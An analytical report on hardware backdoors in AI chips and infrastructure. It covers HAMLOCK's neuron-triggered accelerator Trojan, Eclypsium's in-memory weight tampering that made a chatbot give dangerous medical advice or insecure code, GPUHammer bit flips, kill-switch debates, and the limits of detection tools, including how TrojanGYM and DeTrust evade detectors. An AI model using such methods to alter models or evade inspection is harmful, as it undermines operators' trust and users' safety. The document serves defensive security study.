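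Tools that look for backdoors in models did badly. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that makes a model give wrong answers, but the altered model on its own has no such pattern. Retraining the model didn't remove the backdoor either. In one test, the defender retrained the model on examples of the attack's images, and the one-neuron version still worked every time. The model already classified those images correctly, so the retraining had no errors to correct.

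The circuits increased the chip's area by at most 0.1 percent. They increased power use by 3.4 percent on a compact VGG-16 accelerator and by less than 0.05 percent on the others. These figures come from design software for a 45-nanometer process, not from manufactured chips. The team argues that normal variation between chips would hide such small differences, but it ran no hardware detection tests, so the claim that the Trojan is undetectable is unproven.

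It is also unclear how far the attack applies to data centers. *HAMLOCK* covers custom chips for devices such as cars and sensors, and explicitly excludes commercial GPUs. The attacker must change the model as well as the chip, which is plausible if a customer hands its model to a manufacturer to build into a device. An AI company that loads its own models onto GPUs, and replaces them often, gives the chipmaker no such opportunity. On a chip that runs many models, the attacker would also need to control the software that assigns neurons to circuits.

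The tests covered only image recognition. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, says he expects the trigger to work for language models too, with different payloads, and that his group is working on this (Help Net Security, *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*).

### Changing a chatbot's answers from elsewhere in the server

An attacker may be able to control a model's answers without altering the accelerator. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the security company demonstrated this on an NVIDIA platform in October 2026, with NVIDIA as a partner.

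In one demonstration, the researchers changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. He Yingchen (2026) reports in the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

The attacker needs access to one of two supporting components, rather than the GPU itself, according to Kalaycı (2026) in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish news report. One is the data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor that handles a server's networking and security tasks. The other is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets staff manage the server remotely. From the DPU, an attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The press accounts describe changes to data in memory but none to silicon,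 so this was apparently an attack on unaltered chips.

An operator can check that a model's file is genuine before loading it. A component with enough privileges can still change the weights in memory afterward, according to Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The file would still pass the check, but the running model would give different answers. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports another of Eclypsium's examples, in which a small change makes a model more likely to write insecure code.

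Eclypsium sells products that protect servers and AI infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing this danger. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible, according to Kalaycı. NVIDIA replied that strong protections on memory access block this route. That is consistent with Eclypsium's account that the attack works only if certain protective settings are off. The practical risk therefore depends on how many operators leave them off.

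Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov also demonstrated, in the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, how an attacker could bypass the startup checks on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and then attack the server's memory from there. A backdoor built into a DPU or BMC could give an attacker the same starting position without a break-in. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can be difficult or even impossible to detect, because BMCs often run outside the usual security monitoring.

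### One flipped bit

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) at the University of Toronto did more damage to a model by changing a single bit, using a flaw that nobody had planted. They attacked the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also offer, using an effect called Rowhammer. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and reading some rows very rapidly can disturb the charge in nearby rows, which may turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

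One such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, from 80 percent to 0.1 percent, which is no better than guessing randomly among its 1,000 categories. Each weight was a 16-bit number, and the flip had so much effect because some of those bits are an exponent, which sets the number's size. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 typically makes a weight 65,536 times larger, and that one weight can then swamp the rest of the calculation.

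The figure is the worst result of 50 attempts, in which the team moved the model around in memory so that the flip hit different weights. But on average across five models, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 percent of the original accuracy. The position of the bit mattered more than the number of attempts. The team tried four flips, and the two that hit less important bits had almost no effect.

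The attack worked only when the attacker shared the GPU with the victim and error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, was off. The team found no flips on an A100, a data-center GPU with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080. *GPUThor* (2026) later produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on GPUs, and found that error correction is not a secure defense.

The Toronto attacker needed only permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU, whereas the *HAMLOCK* attacker has to add circuits to the chip and change the model. But the Toronto attack will soon attract attention because it leaves the model almost always wrong, while the *HAMLOCK* attack may go unnoticed because the model is wrong only when the attacker wants. The Toronto result matters for backdoors because it shows how little a payload has to change. A memory supplier could also, in principle, make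 its chips vulnerable to Rowhammer on purpose, and its intent would be hard to prove.

### Shutting down on command

A shutdown is probably the simplest payload, because the Trojan only has to stop the chip's clock or keep resetting the chip. It doesn't need to find a secret or recognize an input. If it also erased settings that the chip needs to start, the damage could be permanent.

The main advantage for an attacker is scale. If the Trojan is in the design, a company that buys all its accelerators from one designer could lose them all at once. Even a partial shutdown could delay a large training run, because the chips constantly exchange results and the failure of a few can hold up the rest until the operator replaces them. Confidential computing wouldn't help, because it protects the secrecy of data, and NVIDIA leaves availability to the operator.

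The main disadvantage of a mass shutdown is that the attacker can probably use it only once, because it would lead to an investigation and customers would stop buying the chips. This makes a shutdown more useful to a state that wants to disable a rival's data centers in a crisis than to a thief or a commercial competitor. A competitor might prefer to make the chips wear out early, which would look like a quality problem.

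### Which effects need a channel into or out of the data center?

| Effect | Channel in | Channel out |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking secrets | Only if the attacker wants to choose what to leak, or when | Yes |
| Corrupting results | Only if the attacker wants to choose the input or the moment | No |
| Shutting down | Yes for a command; no for a built-in timer | No |
| Making false reports | No | Only the route the reports normally take |

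A leak needs a way out, which could be the network, a radio signal or change in power use that someone nearby can measure, or an insider who carries the data out. An attacker exploiting the weakened random number generator needs only a copy of encrypted traffic that was leaving anyway. Strict limits on outgoing data can therefore make leaks much harder, but they don't prevent corrupted results or a shutdown.

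Channels into the data center are harder to close, because a public AI service has to accept input from strangers. King and colleagues' backdoor read its instructions from a network packet that the machine was going to discard. An attacker might similarly hide a trigger in an image or a question for a chatbot. The trigger would have to survive any processing before it reaches the backdoored circuit. This is easier if the attacker has also altered the model, as in *HAMLOCK*.

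A Trojan that contains its own trigger threatens even a data center with no outside connections. *HAMLOCK*'s circuits could stay inactive until the chip had processed a set number of inputs, which might take months. The attacker could not control exactly when the attack began or call it off.

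## Has a chip backdoor ever been found?

Researchers have found undocumented access keys in at least two kinds of commercial chip, but nobody has publicly proved that anyone put them there for spying or sabotage. Other reports of chip backdoors are disputed or came without technical evidence. No published evidence supported the best-known accusation against an AI accelerator, which China's internet regulator made against NVIDIA in 2025.

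### Hidden keys in two commercial chips

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs announced that they had found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA made by the US company Actel and used in military and industrial equipment. According to Takshashila, they extracted a secret key by analyzing the chip's emissions while it ran. The key let them read the chip's configuration, replace its other keys, change low-level features or permanently damage it. An FPGA's configuration is its owner's circuit design, so a thief could copy the product or study it for weaknesses. The function was in the silicon, not the firmware.

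Microsemi, which had bought Actel in 2010, replied that the researchers had not given it enough detail to confirm or refute their claims. It said the key led to a factory test mode, which it had disabled in every chip it shipped. It also said that entering this mode on a customer's chip required the customer's own passcode. Both sides therefore agreed that a privileged test mode existed, but disagreed about whether the passcode protected the chip. Some early news coverage blamed China without evidence. Takshashila considers it unclear whether the manufacturer or someone else in the supply chain was responsible. A leftover manufacturing mode seems the more likely explanation, since most chips have one.

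The second case is clearer. In August 2024, Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab examined contactless cards of the kind that open hotel rooms and office doors. They contained the FM11RF08S, a chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics that is compatible with MIFARE Classic, a widely used card design from the Dutch company NXP. The cards' owner sets secret keys to control who can read the cards. Teuwen found that the chip also accepts an undocumented key, which is the same on every card with this chip. Anyone who knows that key and has a few minutes near a card can recover the owner's keys and then copy the card.

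Teuwen found another such key in the chip's predecessor. That key also worked on some old cards from NXP and the German company Infineon, so a plot by one Chinese company is a less convincing explanation. The key could be a deliberate backdoor or a test function that several products shared, but the security problem for a hotel using these cards is the same in both cases.

### The Supermicro story

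In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server boards made for the US company Supermicro. The servers allegedly reached dozens of companies, including Apple and Amazon, and gave the spies a way into those companies' networks. This would have been a board implant like those described earlier, not a change to an existing chip.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro strongly denied Bloomberg's story, which relied on unnamed sources. Bloomberg stood by its reporting in a 2021 follow-up. According to Takshashila, nobody presented concrete evidence of the chips, and later investigations by security researchers and government agencies did not confirm the claims.

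The lack of a physical example counts heavily against the story. If spies had put extra parts on boards in dozens of companies' data centers, many people could have kept one, photographed it or taken it apart. The story could still be partly true, for example if investigators found a few boards and kept them secret, but the public evidence doesn't support it.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That case is about smuggling and is unrelated to the alleged implants.

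### China's accusation against NVIDIA

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU the company had designed for Chinese customers to stay within US export limits. About two weeks earlier, NVIDIA had said the US government would let it resume H20 sales. The regulator asked for explanations and supporting documents under China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

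The regulator gave two grounds for its suspicion, TRT World (2025) reported. US lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and unnamed "US AI experts" had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. The regulator did not identify a suspicious circuit, piece of firmware or test result.

The first point is true, but it concerns functions that lawmakers wanted to require in future. The second is ambiguous. NVIDIA may well have had the technology to locate its chips, since a chip that can sign messages with a secret key already has most of what a location check needs. That doesn't mean the H20 contained a hidden location function, let alone that anyone could switch the chip off remotely.

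Chinese state media went further than the regulator. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, wrote that NVIDIA's chips could allow "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to Arab News' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company. Some Chinese experts were more careful and discussed how NVIDIA's business would suffer if the risks proved real, in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), a collection of reactions to the summons.

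NVIDIA immediately denied the accusation. A spokesperson said in a statement reported by Fortune (2025) that the company's chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The company later extended the denial to kill switches and spyware in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

Neither side's statements settle whether the chips have a backdoor. NVIDIA would deny a backdoor whether or not there was one, and China wants its companies to depend less on American chips, which gives its officials a reason to cast doubt on them. It's also unclear what proof would have satisfied People's Daily. Even if NVIDIA had handed over its design files, China would still have needed to show that the finished chips matched them.

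Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said he was skeptical because the announcement had so little detail, according to a news report quoted in a reader comment on Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Other readers of the blog, which the security expert Bruce Schneier runs, objected that satellite positioning works badly inside metal racks in a large building, and that a shutdown command has to reach a GPU that may have no direct connection to the internet. A chip could instead stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue, but customers would soon notice that it needed those messages.

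These objections make a remotely operated kill switch less plausible, but they don't rule out a built-in timer that shuts the chip down. The regulator seems to have published no technical findings since, so the accusation remains unproven.

### The US bills that fed the suspicion

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. The original version required exported chips to have security mechanisms that could verify their location. It also directed officials to assess whether to add mechanisms that could slow or disable a chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. China's regulator could therefore cite the bill, but not an actual backdoor.

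Lawmakers have since softened the bill. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 extended the deadline for requiring the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year and made stronger mechanisms optional for the Commerce Department.

In June 2026, the bill's sponsor offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Under this version, chip companies could comply through periodic inspections, statements from trusted operators that all their chips are accounted for, or location checks, so some chips might need no new function. The text doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, but it doesn't forbid the department to require a kill switch. It would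 also require officials to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips and let them require stronger mechanisms later.

The location check works by timing a reply. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with its secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay gives a maximum distance between the server and the chip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, or about 1,000 kilometers if the signal went through optical fiber. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by copying its key to another device.

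*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends combining these timed checks with physical inspections as the most robust and feasible method. According to the report, the checks should produce leads for investigators at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost. The report also warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

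Industry has reportedly made conflicting statements about whether the checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

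By December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The defense bill's negotiated text, released on December 8, includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on the defense bill within days. A former White House official told them that the defense bill would also ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

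China still objects to the US measures. In July 2026, it called the plan to put them in the defense bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But the tracking rules may affect other countries more than China. The June text covers AI chips exported to any foreign country, so many of the tracked chips would be in the data centers of US allies.

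On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of the company's products. The US Commerce Department can use the results in audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

### Is a disclosed tracking or disabling feature a backdoor?

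If a backdoor is hidden by definition, a fully disclosed feature isn't one. Buyers who know about a location check can refuse to buy the chip, block its messages or keep it away from sensitive work. The check reveals the chip's identity and rough position, but doesn't let anyone read the owner's data or stop the chip.

The opposite view is that control matters more than secrecy. Takshashila argues that two well-known features can count as backdoors. One lets the tractor maker John Deere disable stolen tractors remotely. The other is Intel's Management Engine, a small, separate processor in the company's chipsets that can access the computer's memory and network connection. Intel denies that it is a backdoor, but critics object that for a long time owners could not turn it off or audit it.

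NVIDIA takes a similar view of kill switches, comparing them to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale. The company argues that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent weakness, because anyone who learned to operate it could disable the chips. NVIDIA accepts features like "find my phone" because they are optional software under the user's control. Its own Fleet Intelligence tool fits this distinction poorly because, although it is software, it is no longer optional for the cloud companies concerned.

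NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with an openly disclosed way for the government to decrypt users' messages. In 1994, researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users block the government's access while still using the encryption. The Clipper Chip is good evidence that a disclosed backdoor can fail at its purpose and drive customers away. It is weaker evidence that criminals will take over a backdoor, because Blaze's flaw did not let outsiders read anyone's messages.

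A kill switch is much more dangerous to an owner than a location check, but even a location check requires some trust. The firmware that answers the server might do more than its maker discloses, and the replies create a regular channel out of the data center. Digital signatures look random to outsiders, so a chip designed to leak data could hide a few bits of a stolen key in each reply's signature. A buyer who distrusts the chip's designer or the designer's government has good reason to worry about this. For other buyers, having an independent party run the servers and letting outsiders inspect the firmware would remove much of the risk.

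### Why has nobody confirmed a foundry attack?

As of May 2024, Takshashila had found no publicly confirmed case of a commercial chip being maliciously altered, at a foundry or anywhere else. No confirmed case has since emerged from the H20 dispute. Laboratory demonstrations, including the A2 attack, show that such changes are possible. The lack of confirmed cases has at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

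| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Foundry attacks are rare | Inspectors keep finding nothing, even as they examine more chips with better methods |
| Attackers have cheaper routes | Confirmed attacks mostly involve firmware, stolen keys, deliveries or the designer; foundry attacks become more common if defenders close those routes |
| Backdoors pass as bugs | Researchers keep finding unexplained flaws that would be useful to a spy, and leaked documents eventually show that some were deliberate |
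| Attacks go undetected | Cases start to appear once inspection improves or an insider talks |

The second explanation has the most direct support. NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how agency staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the packages on to their targets. In 2020, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and rigged its products for decades to read other governments' messages. Neither operation required a spy agency to alter a chip at someone else's foundry.

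The Crypto AG case also shows that a backdoor can take decades to come to light. Some customers had suspicions, but the full story came out 50 years after the purchase. The case also weakens the argument that a company would never sabotage its own products, since Crypto AG's secret owners cared more about intelligence than about the company's reputation.

Foundry attacks may be rare because the risk to the attacker outweighs the gain. So many chips would carry the backdoor that a single discovery could expose the whole operation and ruin the foundry. For this reason, Takshashila expects attackers to prefer selective attacks on valuable targets. The risk would matter less to a government that expected to use the backdoor once, at the start of a war.

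If backdoors can be disguised as bugs, that helps explain the lack of known design backdoors more than the lack of known foundry attacks. A designer can call a suspicious circuit a mistake or a forgotten test function, as might have happened with the ProASIC3. A foundry that added a circuit would have no such excuse, because the circuit wouldn't be in the designer's layout. The exception is an attack that makes chips wear out early, which could pass as poor manufacturing.

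The fourth explanation is the hardest to dismiss, because few people look for backdoors in finished chips and the available methods have serious limits. A company that found a backdoor might also keep quiet. Takshashila notes that disclosure can hurt a chipmaker more than a software company, partly because a flaw in silicon may be impossible to repair.

The lack of known cases is more reassuring if someone would probably have found and reported an attack. Suppose a person initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some widely used chip contains a foundry backdoor. If past inspections had a 90 percent chance of exposing it, the lack of any report should reduce that estimate to about 9 percent. If they had only a 1 percent chance, the estimate should fall only to 49.7 percent. Nobody knows the true detection rate, but for leading-edge accelerators it is probably much closer to 1 percent,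 because a full inspection would have to cover billions of transistors and destroy the chip.

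## Can tests or the chip's own security features show that it is clean?

A buyer can check a chip without damaging it by testing its outputs, measuring its power use and other physical signals, studying its design code, or checking the chip's own security reports. Each method can rule out some backdoors, but none can show that a finished accelerator is free of them.

### Testing the chip's answers

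A functional test gives the chip inputs and checks its outputs. This catches manufacturing faults and any always-on Trojan that changes the outputs. It catches a Trojan with a trigger only if the tester happens to activate the trigger.

According to *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026), a hardware Trojan's trigger is often just one of 2<sup>64</sup> possible states. If the trigger is one exact 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion random values a second for a year makes about 3.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> attempts at 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values, and has about a 0.17 percent chance of hitting it. Reaching an even chance would take about 400 years.

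Testing many copies of the chip at once helps, but the attacker can cancel the advantage by making the trigger longer.

| Trigger | Chance of a hit in a year with one chip | Chance with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit value | Near certain within a minute | Near certain within a second |
| One 64-bit value | 0.17 percent | 82 percent |
| One 128-bit value, or two 64-bit values in a row | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> |

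A test can trigger a Trojan without the tester noticing the effect. For example, a Trojan that leaks a key through tiny changes in power use leaves every output correct. Random inputs also won't trigger a Trojan whose timer runs out next year, and they are unlikely to trigger A2, which needs a program that rapidly repeats one operation.

Behnam (2018), in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, describes MERO, a method that improves on random test inputs by choosing ones that make rarely used signals switch many times, because attackers tend to build triggers from such signals. Code coverage, a common measure of how much of the design code the tests have run, is less helpful because a Trojan can go undetected even at 100 percent coverage. For example, a line of code that compares every input with a secret value counts as covered even if no test input matches that value.

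### Comparing power, timing and emissions

Every circuit draws power, takes time to switch and gives off a weak electromagnetic field. An extra circuit may change these slightly even while it is inactive. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) distinguishes a dormant Trojan, which may leave a subtle trace in the chip's power use, from an active one, which changes it much more. An inspector who measures these effects could therefore find a Trojan without knowing its trigger.

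Testers usually compare the suspect chip with a reference chip. If the suspect chip draws more power when running the same program, an added circuit may be the cause. But the comparison misses any backdoor that both chips share, including one that the foundry put in the masks. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) notes that a trusted reference is often difficult and expensive to obtain for modern chips.

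Normal manufacturing variation makes tampering hard to detect even with a good reference. Transistors differ slightly in size and doping, so two clean chips of the same design draw different amounts of power and run at slightly different speeds. Suppose the power draw of clean chips differs by 5 percent. A2's trigger used at most half a microwatt in a processor that drew at least 6,000 microwatts. That is less than 0.01 percent of the processor's power, and about 600 times smaller than the variation between clean chips. In an accelerator that draws 1,000 watts, the same trigger would account for one part in two billion.

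Repeating the measurement removes random noise from the instruments, but not the real differences between chips. An inspector can do better by measuring one small region of the chip at a time, so that an added circuit makes up more of the signal. Popryho and colleagues point out that temperature and supply voltage also affect the readings, and that an unusual reading shows only roughly where the Trojan is.

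Some researchers propose these measurements as a quick way to decide which chips deserve a closer look. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model on power recordings from a small microcontroller running clean software, so that it could flag recordings that looked different. They imitated tampering by changing the microcontroller's firmware, not its circuits. One change, a hidden command that the test program never used, served as a control because a command that never runs shouldn't show up in the recordings.

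The model works for only one type of chip running one program. A new firmware version or clock setting may require retraining it on devices known to be clean. The team suggests setting the alarm so that 1 to 5 percent of clean devices trigger it. NVIDIA ships roughly 72,000 Rubin GPUs each month, so testing them all would produce 720 to 3,600 false alarms. Thummala and colleagues estimate that a full laboratory examination takes days to weeks per device, and some of its techniques destroy the chip.

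*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a method that needs no reference chip because it looks for unexplained differences within a chip's own electromagnetic emissions. In tests on encryption circuits with four different Trojans, the method clearly separated the emissions of an activated Trojan from normal ones. However, the Trojan has to activate during the measurement, so a 128-bit trigger would defeat this method as easily as it defeats functional tests.

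### Proving that the design code is safe

A reviewer with the design code can look for a backdoor before manufacturing begins. Formal verification goes further than reading or running the code because it uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input, so a 64-bit trigger does not by itself prevent detection.

One kind of proof shows that a design obeys a particular rule, such as "no ordinary program can read the operating system's memory". If the design breaks the rule, the proof software can often produce a sequence of inputs that triggers the violation. Trying to prove this rule should have exposed the first backdoor by King and colleagues, which switched off that protection.

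Equivalence checking is a way to prove that two versions of a design behave identically. As Behnam explains, the software connects both versions to the same inputs and searches for an input that makes their outputs differ. If it proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent. A company can use this to check that its design tools added nothing when they turned the code into a netlist.

David Landoll of Siemens EDA, which sells formal verification tools, says only formal proof can definitively show that a problem is absent. He says other tests show only that the inputs tried didn't expose the problem. But he also says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Vulnerabilities Difficult To Detect In Verification Flow* that formal tools can't process a whole design at once if it approaches billions of gates. For very large designs, engineers can use a simpler structural analysis to confirm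 that blocks are isolated from each other, for example that no unexpected wire leads to the root of trust, and reserve full proofs for small, critical parts.

A proof also covers only the rules that someone wrote down. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband argue in *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) that formal methods can't establish that a whole design is free of Trojans, because that would take a complete specification of what the chip may do, and such specifications exist only for restricted kinds of design. For example, a proof that a key never reaches the network connection doesn't rule out a circuit that makes the chip wear out early. AI may greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but someone still has to choose the right rules.

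The person who runs the tools is another weak point. Landoll says the only way he knows to detect an attacker in that job is to have someone else repeat the work, which would double the cost. Baker and colleagues consider rerunning the design tools to check that the code produces the claimed layout. This is expensive because a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The tools also may not give the same result twice.

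Even a perfect proof that the code is safe does not show that the silicon is safe, because the proof covers only a mathematical model of the circuit. A2's capacitor and the dopants altered by Becker and colleagues would not appear in that model. A buyer with such a proof must still show that the layout matches the code and that the chip matches the layout.

### AI tools that search designs

AI tools can search a design for suspicious patterns without a complete specification. Their best published scores are very high but come from tests on small designs or known types of Trojan.

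*TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models trained on hardware code to detect Trojans. The researchers had GPT-4.1 plant Trojans in about 4,000 small public designs, and their best detectors found about 99 percent of the infected designs in the test set. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, found 94 percent without special training. An older tool, GNN4TJ, was right only 27 percent of the time on the designs it could process.

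The false-alarm rate matters more in practice than these scores suggest. The detectors' reported results imply that they also flagged roughly 4 percent of clean designs. Those false alarms had little effect in the experiment, where four out of five designs contained a Trojan. If only one design block in 1,000 contained one, the same rate would produce about 40 false alarms for every real Trojan.

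Tools that search netlists try to identify the gates that belong to a Trojan. In Whitten and colleagues' test on 11,392 gates, their main detector found 50 of the 72 Trojan gates (69 percent) and wrongly flagged 54 others, or 4.7 false alarms per 1,000 gates. At that rate, it would raise nearly 5 million false alarms on a design with a billion gates.

Results like these may also be too optimistic. Many researchers test on Trust-Hub, a public collection that contains several copies of the same circuits with different Trojans. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test, the detector has already seen most of the test circuit. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured the effect of this overlap in 16 netlists based on five circuits.

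| How the team split the data | Trojan gates found | Clean gates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gates from all netlists mixed together | 93.7 percent | 0.11 percent |
| Every copy of the tested circuit kept out of training | 54.9 percent | 0.74 percent |

The figures are for XGBoost, the type of detector that Whitten and colleagues used. Performance varied widely between the five circuits, which are too few to predict how well the detector would work on an accelerator. But the second row is closer to what someone checking a new design would face. Whitten and colleagues split their data at random, so their results probably also overstate how well the detector would work on a new design.

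Nader Tehrani and colleagues did better with handwritten rules. They used designs from a 2025 contest in which the design-software company Cadence asked entrants to find ten known types of Trojan in netlists. Their program averaged 2.957 points out of 3 on the infected designs and processed all 60 test cases in under a minute. Each rule matches the structure of one type of Trojan, such as a chain of storage cells that leaks a key, so a Trojan with a new structure might not match any of them.

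*ADVERSARIAL* presents a method that doesn't need examples of Trojans. It learns the patterns that recur in a design and ranks every element by how unusual its connections are. The top 10 percent of the ranking contained about 90 percent of the Trojan elements on the larger designs and 60 percent on average over all designs. The largest design had 9.87 million elements, 171 of which belonged to Trojans. An inspector would have to examine nearly a million elements to find 154 of those 171, although finding a few might be enough to trace the rest.

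This is an advance in scale, since Popryho and colleagues had reported in 2025 that other detectors failed on designs with millions of connections. But modern accelerators are thousands of times larger still. Ordinary test and power-saving circuits can also look like Trojans, and the Trust-Hub designs in the experiment had no built-in test circuits that the tool could have mistaken for one.

Attackers can use the same tools to improve their Trojans. Behnam describes an early example in which an attack called DeTrust evaded FANCI, a detector that flagged wires that rarely affected a circuit's output. DeTrust spread the trigger over several steps so that each part looked ordinary. AI can now automate this process. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes TrojanGYM, a system that keeps rearranging a Trojan until an AI detector misses it. A clean result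 from a publicly available detector is therefore weak evidence that a chip has no Trojan if an attacker could have tested one on that detector first.

### Asking the chip to report on itself

Attestation is much cheaper than any of these inspections because a verifier can check the signed fingerprint of the chip's firmware remotely. It helps detect when an intruder has replaced the firmware on an otherwise sound chip.

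Attestation cannot show that the chip itself is clean. The signature comes from the chip's own hardware, so the Verifier must already trust that hardware to trust what it signs. The fingerprint also covers only software, so a chip with a Trojan in its arithmetic units would produce the same valid attestation as a clean chip. A Trojan in the root of trust could sign the fingerprint of approved firmware while different firmware was running.

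Firmware has the same problem on a smaller scale. Baker and colleagues explain that firmware attests to its own identity by reporting a fingerprint when the chip starts, so a malicious version might report a clean version's fingerprint. They compare this to a compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) that hides its own malicious changes. To rule this out, they suggest taking sample chips apart and scanning the memory that holds the first startup code. They still expect attestation to catch less sophisticated firmware Trojans.

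The list of approved fingerprints normally comes from the chip's designer. If the Verifier distrusts the designer, Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover and Verifier create the list together by simulating a correct startup on a system both trust. They also warn that someone could run approved firmware during a check and replace it afterward. Asking for attestations at random times and allowing little time to answer would make this harder.

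The Verifier also needs to know that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip. Open-source root-of-trust designs exist, and a small open design is much easier to review than a whole accelerator. But Baker and colleagues note that such a block could be a decoy, present on the chip but without the connections it needs to enforce anything.

### How well have on-chip security features held up?

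Startup checks and encrypted memory make ordinary attacks harder, and manufacturers now use them widely. But they have failed repeatedly, sometimes in ways that no update could fix. Baker and colleagues give the example of Apple's boot ROM, startup code that the factory writes permanently into the chip. Researchers found a flaw in it that Apple couldn't fix in chips it had already sold. Other manufacturers tried to make their startup checks impossible to turn off, but left flaws that let attackers bypass them. Lyakhov bypassed startup checks on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a processor used in AI servers.

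Confidential computing has done worse against attackers with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with Intel and AMD processors. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turned the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled form, and the repetition revealed enough to recover secret keys, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation.

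With those keys, the team could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. They showed that this also undermines confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on a protected processor in the same server. An AI company could receive a valid attestation while the data center's staff read its model. The attack needed no Trojan and no change to the GPU.

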